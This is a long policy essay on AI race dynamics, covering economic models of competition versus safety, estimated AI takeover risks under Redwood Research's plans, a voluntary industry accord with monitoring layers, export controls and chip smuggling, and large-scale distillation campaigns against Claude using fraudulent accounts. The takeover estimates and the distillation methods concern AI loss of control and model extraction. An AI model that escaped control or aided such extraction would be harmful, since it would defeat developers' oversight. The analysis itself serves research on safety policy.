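Companies also need to notice when the dangerous period begins. In its August risk report, Anthropic treated the risks from its AI-assisted research as low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A late warning matters because progress is fastest and a pause is least useful near the end of the takeoff.

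### Plans for different leads

Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep misaligned AI under control, ties strategy to the available lead in *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* (2025):

- In Plan A, strong international cooperation gives about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff.
- In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety.
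- In Plan C, the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on preventing misalignment, then hands the work over to AI systems that may be only roughly ready for it.
- In Plan D, the company gives little support, and a small team inside it does what it can with limited compute.

A fifth case, Plan E, covers a world where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The estimated risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7 per cent under Plan A to 75 per cent under Plan E. These estimates are judgements too, and since the plans differ in both time and willingness to act, the figures don't show how much of the difference in risk comes from time alone.

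Chhabra's estimate of a six-to-nine-month American lead fits Plan C. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need a year to catch up if the leader stopped altogether, which would just reach Plan B. But a longer lead alone doesn't move a company from Plan D to Plan C, because its managers also have to be willing to use the lead for safety. Amodei is willing in principle, but two or three days is a small part of even a two-month lead.

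Amodei and the AI Futures Project also disagree about how much time is enough. Amodei writes that with the right choices companies can make the risks "very small". Lifland replies that this would take many years of slowdown, because he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. No plausible American lead is that long. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would have American companies resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

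## Whether competition draws effort away from safety

A developer with close rivals has a reason to spend extra time and compute on speed rather than safety. Economists have modeled this choice mathematically, and in most of their models competition makes developers less careful than they would be under a common rule. The results differ on what makes the problem better or worse, including whether it helps to have fewer rivals, fewer chips or less knowledge of what rivals are doing.

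### The first model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), a technical report published in a journal in 2016, introduced a model that much of the later work builds on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

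Suppose there are n teams, and none knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

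With µ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero with two teams and 60 per cent with five. A higher µ also lowers the risk, because skill then decides the race and teams gain little by cutting corners on safety.

In the model, teams that know more about capability usually face a higher risk of disaster. For two fully hostile teams, with µ (the importance of capability relative to corner-cutting) set at 2, the chance of disaster is zero when nobody knows anyone's capability, 33 per cent when each team knows its own, and 42 per cent when each knows both. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But when enmity is low and corner-cutting matters a lot, for example, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

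When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its gap over the second team divided by enmity. This supports keeping a lead, but a policy that widens the lead can still reduce safety if it also increases enmity. For example, a leader with a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.8. If export controls widened the gap to 0.5 but doubled enmity to 1, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.5.

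### More rivals and fewer chips

In that model, a team gives up part of its score to be safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead has each firm divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that affects every firm.

Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them toward speed. If one company has all 90,000 chips, it has no rivals. If three companies have 30,000 each, each devotes a larger share to speed because a rival might otherwise reach AGI first. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

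The model also has a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI even after allowing for the risk. In larger markets, they expect to lose but race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an account by the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win. This could explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. They may also sincerely want rules that bind everyone, because such rules would relieve the pressure on their own company.

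Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also reduce the danger because developers have room to work on safety as well as speed, but it increases the danger once the number of firms passes a critical threshold.

A policy that cuts developers' compute would have the opposite effect. It would delay AGI whether there are few firms or many, but it would make AGI less dangerous only if there are many. With few firms, AGI would be more dangerous because developers would lose the room for safety work. To predict the effect of taking a fifth of the chips from each of three companies, a government would need to know whether those companies want AGI for its own sake or are pursuing it only because the others are. If other executives share Amodei's belief that developers can build AI safely, the industry is probably below the critical size, and a general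 cut in compute would delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

Export controls, however, reduce compute only for the followers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models compute prices, which can be the same for all developers or different for each. In the model, developers buy compute and use it for performance, which helps them win, or for safety, which lowers the odds of a disaster. Better performance can also make a system harder to keep safe.

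When the price of compute rises for two identical developers, the effect on safety depends on three numbers. Using 1 per cent more compute for safety improves a developer's odds of avoiding disaster by α per cent. Using 1 per cent more for performance improves performance by β per cent. Each 1 per cent of extra performance worsens the odds of avoiding disaster by θ per cent. A higher compute price makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

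For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, and developers halve their compute without changing how they divide it. If θ is 1.5, each developer's odds of avoiding disaster improve by 19 per cent, because its weaker system is much easier to control. If θ is 0.5, the odds worsen by 16 per cent, because the loss of safety research outweighs the easier control. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. People who expect alignment to become much harder as AI improves have more reason to favour expensive compute.

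When prices differ between developers, a large enough subsidy to one of them can make a disaster as unlikely as a regulator wants, because that developer can afford both to win and to be careful. But Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more productive or safety-conscious than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely.

An export control resembles such a subsidy because it gives American developers a price advantage in compute, though it does this by raising the price for Chinese developers rather than lowering it for American ones. In the main version of the paper's model, any developer can cause a disaster, so a follower that responds to more expensive chips by cutting safety adds to the danger even if it never catches up. The model is therefore a much stronger argument for a commanding lead than for a lead of a few months.

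### When a second rival is worse than a third

An earlier paper casts doubt on the advice to have fewer competitors. Mattias Polborn, who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, had reached a different result a year before in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In that paper's model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone.

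The least careful player determines the risk for everyone, so a player with tighter restrictions than its rivals loses strength without becoming any safer. All the players therefore end up equally reckless, and the one that most wants to win alone determines how reckless they are. If a small advantage is very likely to decide the contest, they abandon restrictions altogether, even if they care far more about surviving than winning.

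A single developer would be safer than two, but two can be more dangerous than three or more. With many developers, a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins, so each has less reason to take risks for it. Under Polborn's formula, adding a third developer reduces the pressure to take risks if even the developer that values winning most would gain less from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe. The pressure increases if that developer would gain more than it would lose.

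The two models describe different decisions. In Polborn's model, caution costs no money, as when a company decides how much an AI agent may do without supervision. In the later model, caution uses up part of a limited budget, as when firms divide chips between training and safety experiments. Reducing an industry from five companies to two could therefore improve how they use their compute but make them more reckless about what they release. One developer is better than two in both models, though neither covers what a single developer might do with its power.

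Competition can also make companies too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes two firms that can release a product now or test it first. A large advantage from being first pushes them to release too early. Having similar systems does too, because if one is safe, the other is likely to be safe as well. But if testing reveals little, each firm may wait to learn from the other's release. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, firms go from rushing, to waiting too long for each other, to holding back as they should. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm, so it suits faulty products better than an AI that has escaped human control.

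### When competitors can hold back without a law

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch and respond to each other instead of choosing once. Each can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time.

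Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. The authors compare two patterns of behaviour. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are level rise together with the safety threshold, and a firm that is ahead may stop to let its rival catch up. The outcome depends on the hazard that a race would create:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable. The extra profits from going faster outweigh the danger even when both firms do it.
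- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either pattern is stable. Both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing isn't. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps going.

Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a firm's profits by 65 per cent, a year of the rival's development lowers them by a third, and the safety threshold rises at half of full speed. If the hazard is the same at every level above the threshold, the firms race when the chance of disaster is below about 5 per cent a year, pace when it is above about 22 per cent, and may do either in between. If safety work raised the threshold at three quarters of full speed instead, these limits would fall to about 2.5 and 12 per cent. Funding safety research can therefore make restraint easier to sustain as well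 as making AI safer directly.

The limits are high because the firms count only their own lost profits. A 3 per cent chance of disaster every year would alarm most governments, but the firms in the first example would still race. The leader also keeps racing if capability is already far above the safety threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

Hidden capabilities also weaken restraint. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so a rival learns only after a delay that a company has sped up. If a firm races in secret for six months while safety advances at half of full speed, it gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. The rival would then respond too late for the threat of a response to deter the firm. In the middle range of hazard, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and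 Koh suggest that evaluators inside each company could shorten the delay by revealing progress before release. This gives Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators a second purpose, because a company has less to fear from going slowly if it knows it would find out early that a rival was racing.

This seems to contradict the first model, where knowledge of rivals made disaster more likely. The teams in that model choose a safety level once and can't punish each other afterwards, so they learn only how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can see its rival speed up can also respond. In a 2022 model that Jensen and colleagues cite, revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in a fierce race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. AI companies continually release new systems and adjust their plans, so Fudenberg and Koh's model, with its repeated responses,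 describes them better than the first. But revealing a rival's position without any means of restraint could still speed up a close race.

The disagreement is sharper over whether greater danger makes competitors careful. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it doesn't, because a catastrophe would harm a developer just as much if a rival caused it. Suppose AGI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100 for everyone, whoever deploys it, and the first to deploy it successfully wins 10. Deploying first is worth 8 − 20 = −12, while letting the rival go first is worth −20. A developer should therefore deploy first, even though it expects a net loss. Raising the loss to 1,000 lowers both values by 180, so deploying first is still better.

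The argument depends on the rival being certain to deploy an equally dangerous system. If a developer's own pause makes disaster less likely, the size of the disaster matters again, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the most advanced firm determines the hazard and can reduce it by stopping. Real leaders are somewhere between these two cases. A leader's pause reduces the danger more if followers depend on copying the leader than if they can reach the same level on their own.

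Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, and sharing the winner's prize so that rivals lose less by coming second. Tan also summarises a model from RAND, an American research institute, in which rivals can agree to hold back if misalignment would harm them more than being first would benefit them. RAND's own analysis suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration. Tan accepts that such cooperation is possible before a race begins but considers it much harder once one is under way.

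### Three companies and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* extends Gan's single-company takeoff model to three competing companies. Each company chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research and keeps 5 per cent for safety. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all three. Otherwise, they share a market in which one company wins an extra prize. Finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning the prize, so a company that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals wins it 55 per cent of the time, instead of a third.

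| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
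| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions of the single-company model, but the 69 months is a result. It describes the common rule that would maximise the companies' joint profits, given the danger and a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. The rule nearly stops capability research, so further progress comes mostly from growing stocks of chips. It is so strict partly because the companies in the model have no foreign rivals and lose nothing when customers wait for better AI. A government that worried about foreign rivals or about customers waiting would probably choose something closer to the 12-month version, which still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

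Companies in a race accept another month of delay only if it lowers the industry's total hazard by at least 0.083, while under the common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Most of the difference, 0.075, comes from the contest, in which a company that arrives earlier takes the prize from the others. Shared hazard accounts for 0.005, because each company bears only a third of the danger its own research adds to the total.

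Those figures slightly overstate how much of the danger the contest explains. If speed stopped affecting who wins, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, closing 91 per cent of the gap between the race and the common rule. But if each company first had to count all the danger its research created, the chance would fall to 33 per cent, and removing the contest after that would close only the last 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other: a company that ignores two thirds of the danger needs only a third as much reward to justify going faster. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 rather than 75 per cent.

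Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the three companies would put half their compute into capability research, as the scenario required, so these results are not evidence that prizes are what drive real companies. If takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest produces that behaviour, and the division between the two forces no longer applies.

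Adding companies makes the race worse in this model, as in the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but for a different reason. Each new company brings its own chips, so compute per company doesn't fall. The race worsens because each company has one more competitor to take the prize from and a smaller share of the danger.

If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and the race would end. Each company's research would also advance all the others, so each would feel the full effect of the danger it created, and all would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. Publication in practice falls well short of this. A company that publishes after a delay keeps a head start, and one that keeps some research private still has a reason to hurry. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, which the model omits. Releasing the weights of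 a finished model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, is only a partial step, because the company can continue its next project in private.

A single company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful because, in their model, a convincing promise to go slowly leads competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, when there are three companies, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would earn without it, and by speeding up if it is worth less.

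### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. As Gan describes it, the accord asks each company to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons
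- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may raise antitrust concerns. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not limit how fast a company develops AI. According to its text, some of the steps might later become law.

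In the three-company model, such an accord doesn't slow the race, because a company gains as much from speed after signing as before. It could still lower the risk by increasing safety work. If every company raised its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. But the companies would offset some of the extra protection by going faster, raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of compute by diverting compute from serving customers. If they kept the same safety share and also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 per cent.

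Better safety research has a similar side effect. If companies learned 25 per cent more from each month of it, the risk would fall to 63 per cent if they kept to their old speed. But they speed up because the danger is lower, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent. In Gan's tests of more productive safety research, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit.

The result that the accord leaves speed unchanged follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. Companies in the model choose one research share for the whole takeoff, and an audit can affect that choice only by making AI safer. In practice, an auditor might find a dangerous flaw, and the board committee might hold the AI model back until the company had fixed it. That would slow the company without any rule on speed. The audits could also help companies trust each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, if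 the results revealed unreleased capabilities to competitors. The accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so it does little to shorten the time a company can race before its competitors notice. Requiring companies to publish even a rough measure of their internal progress would add little to the text and would make mutual restraint easier to sustain.

### An experiment with volunteers

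All these models assume that competitors calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. Participants played in pairs, each choosing between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the player one step forward, while an Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

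Unsafe choices also raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. That risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, for instance, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions: that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. In the planned comparison, participants chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 per cent or 90 per cent. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk didn't predict their choices.

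The other findings are exploratory: the researchers looked for patterns after their planned tests had failed. They analyzed 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later, though this link was weaker after controlling for the other factors.

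The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also depended on the player's own last move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that being ahead, if anything, made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

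Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated a population that follows four simple strategies, such as always choosing Unsafe, or choosing Safe first and then copying the opponent. The simulation reproduced the broad differences between the groups, but it fitted best when choices were very random. It shows that imitation could produce the observed behaviour, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

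The experiment can't show how much competition reduces safety, because every participant was competing and there was no comparison group of people developing the same technology alone. It also left out the shared danger that is central to the models. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a loss of control over AI would harm careful and careless developers alike. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people who take that many chances with their own winnings would take more with everyone's, or hold back out of concern for others.

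Companies and governments also differ from individuals making quick choices for small stakes. A company has safety staff who can object, investors who want growth and lawyers who worry about liability, and it can spend months on a decision. A government has spies, allies and voters, and can sign treaties. Any of these could weaken or strengthen the tendency to copy a rival's risky move. Investors, for example, might see a competitor's release and demand a quick response. Better evidence would come from company records that show how much compute and staff time went to safety before and after a rival released a stronger model. Anthropic's figures cover only one week, which is too short to show whether competition changed the share of resources it gave to safety.

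## Whether export controls hold rivals back, and what they do to safety work in China

A trailing AI developer that loses access to chips may slow down, cut its safety work or do both, and models of competition give different predictions. Export controls have put Chinese developers in this position since 2022 by making advanced computing power scarce and expensive for them, yet in mid-2026 their best AI models were only about six months behind American ones. There is much less evidence about their safety work, and the main tests and company announcements don't link that work to the controls.

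### How far behind Chinese models are

The most careful public measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released in June 2026. The model's overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2's, which OpenAI released in December 2025, about six months earlier. In cyberattack skills it matched an Anthropic model from February, a gap of four months. Chhabra's average of six to nine months is a little longer than either gap.

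The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. These are some of CAISI's scores, in per cent, for two Chinese and three American models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions, public) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs, public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
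| PortBench (rewriting software in another language, private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

Every model scores near the maximum on the science questions, and the Chinese models look level with the American ones. On PortBench, whose tasks CAISI keeps private, the best American model scores nearly twice as high as either Chinese model. The private test is probably the better measure, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

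Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and was clearly better at cyberattacks. In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. In a separate set of 41 tasks, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading American models did so in 20 tasks on average.

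China might have been behind even without controls, so these gaps don't measure what the controls achieved. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy towards China in the Biden White House, said the controls' effect should grow over time. He said a developer could still make a good model with relatively few chips in 2025, but each generation needs more of them. The lag in months hasn't clearly grown yet, although the same lag means a larger gap in capability if American progress has sped up.

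### The chips that Chinese developers can get

Chinese developers get computing power from Chinese factories, licensed imports, smugglers and data centres abroad. The factories supply little of it. In the Institute for Progress projections that Alexander used, smuggling cuts the American advantage in new computing power for 2026 from 31-fold to tenfold. China would therefore add about 3 per cent of the American amount without smuggling and 10 per cent with it, so smuggled chips would make up about two thirds of its new computing power. McGuire thought that the H200 sales Washington had approved might equal everything Chinese factories could make in a year.

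Smuggled chips are hard to count. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have been smuggled into China. The article also reports that, according to financing documents seen by Bloomberg, Moonshot agreed in August 2026 to pay $64.8 million to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, which need a licence for sale to China. The servers were in the western Chinese city of Qingyang and belonged to a company whose website describes it as a drone distributor. That company had bought them from one that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner.

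Bloomberg estimated that the rent was about 350 per cent above the American rate, or 4.5 times as much, so a given budget would buy only about 22 per cent as much computing power. One disputed contract doesn't establish a market price, but if the premium is typical, the ban makes computing power much more expensive even when it fails to keep the chips out.

Renting chips abroad was easier because the law mostly allowed it until November 2026. McGuire acknowledged that DeepSeek could have trained its V4 model entirely on Microsoft, Amazon or Google cloud services without breaking any American rule. In early November 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described Moonshot's search for Nvidia chips in European data centres.

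KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for Kimi K3's development. The White House has also accused Moonshot, its developer, of using banned chips. K3 is therefore good evidence that the controls had large gaps. Commentators treated the model as a sign that Chinese companies can approach the frontier with limited hardware, but it is poor evidence that they can do without American chips.

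Even with those chips, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers days after releasing K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them, according to Shen (2026) in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. A shortage alone doesn't prove that the controls work, since McGuire says every American AI company is also short of computing power. The higher prices that Chinese companies pay for computing power are better evidence.

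### What losing overseas chips would do

The November rule on remote access targets chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to KIberblick, the rule applies to data centres outside the United States, which would leave open the route through American clouds that McGuire described.

People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that losing all overseas computing power could lengthen the time between its major models from six months to at least a year, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027.

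Suppose Moonshot is six months behind an American company and each new model still brings the same improvement. Doubling the interval between models would halve Moonshot's speed, so after a year it would be 12 months of work behind if the American company kept going at full speed. If the American company instead halved its own speed to work on safety, Moonshot would still be six months of work behind at the end of the year, whereas at its old speed it would have caught up. For someone who wants a lead in order to slow down safely, preventing that catch-up is the most useful thing the controls could do.

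The estimate comes from anonymous insiders and is for a complete loss of access, which hasn't happened. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences. A longer interval might also bring larger improvements, and another Chinese company with more chips at home could take Moonshot's place.

Early signs suggest that the rule is having an effect. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. If American developers rent the data centres' chips, the rule will extend the American lead partly by speeding up American AI development. That helps Trump's purpose more than Amodei's, because the extra chips would bring dangerous capabilities sooner unless the American companies agreed not to use them to develop such capabilities.

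### Checking where chips are

The Qingyang servers case shows why export controls are hard to enforce when they provide no way to track a chip after its sale. Mallaby says only about three people in the US government are assigned to check goods bound for China for violations.

A location check would supply some of this information. A trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills in the annual defence package, would require such checks on exported chips.

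Such a check could reveal that a server the seller had shipped to Malaysia was now in Qingyang. It would be less useful for chips already in China, because their owners could refuse to install the necessary software, and it would not detect a Chinese company renting a chip that is still in its approved country. To detect those rentals, data centres would have to verify who their customers are, and Ansari warns that a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several others. Software that recognises AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic has reached 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

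### Distillation as a way round the controls

Distillation lets a Chinese company benefit from American chips without buying or renting any, because the company copies a model that an American developer has already paid to train. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, finds that the practice has spread from university experiments into industry, though it quotes no official order to copy American models. Distillation can require little data. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to improve an Alibaba model.

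Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported distillation on a much larger scale. It accused three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The companies gained access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers.

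The companies wanted more than correct answers. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers step by step, which gave DeepSeek examples of how to reason. It also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards when training its own model by trial and error.

Later reports gave larger figures. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI laboratory had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September, Anthropic was reporting five campaigns with almost 200 million exchanges, and it attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba (Begeek, *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude*, 2026). Some companies secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, according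 to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic's detection may have improved over those months, so the totals don't show how fast distillation grew.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Chhabra estimates that it has halved the American lead. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and supports the chip controls, so it has an interest in showing that their success doesn't come from ingenuity. It also argues that large-scale distillation still requires advanced chips, so the controls limit it to some extent.

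Better evidence comes from what happened when American companies made distillation harder. Anthropic says it has built systems to detect suspicious patterns of requests, tightened identity checks, shared information with other companies and begun developing ways to make its models' answers less useful for training. Seth reports that Chhabra said in July the company was closing accounts on the order of millions a week. In November Z.ai missed its target date for GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If losing access to American models' answers helped delay GLM-5.5, Z.ai must have depended on them to some degree.

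But when OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it turned to distilling models from Google and Meta, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). One company's defences therefore achieve little if its competitors leave theirs weak, and Anthropic has called for a joint response by AI companies, cloud providers and governments. Governments have less to enforce here than with chips because distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

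Distillation also affects how much time a leader would gain by stopping. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. A follower that depends this closely on the leader would have no new models to distill if the leader stopped, so it could take much longer to catch up than its lag suggests.

### Whether scarcity makes Chinese developers stronger

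Critics of the controls argue that Chinese engineers learn to use chips more efficiently when chips are scarce, and that Chinese chipmakers gain customers they wouldn't otherwise have. In the long run, these critics say, this would make China a stronger and more independent competitor.

Some evidence supports the part about efficiency. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. Liu (2026) reported in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* that an earlier model, Kimi K3, had revived doubts about the expensive American approach, though analysts still expected demand for computing power to rise.

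However, Z.ai's description of GLM-5.2 was more favourable than CAISI's measurements, and K3 relied on foreign chips. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it found that they cost more and performed worse than American ones. McGuire also mentions private speculation that DeepSeek's famously cheap model really cost about $500 million. American companies are short of chips too, so they have similar reasons to use them efficiently, and they can study the designs that Chinese companies publish. If both countries adopt an efficient method, the one with ten times the computing power keeps its advantage.

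Catching up with Nvidia is difficult even for companies that face no controls. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's American competitors, AMD and Intel, had narrowed the gap but not enough to threaten its dominance. They also estimated that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at a common type of AI arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, the 23.6-fold gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips equals about six and a half years of progress, and the 3.54-fold gap under the looser rules equals about two and a half.

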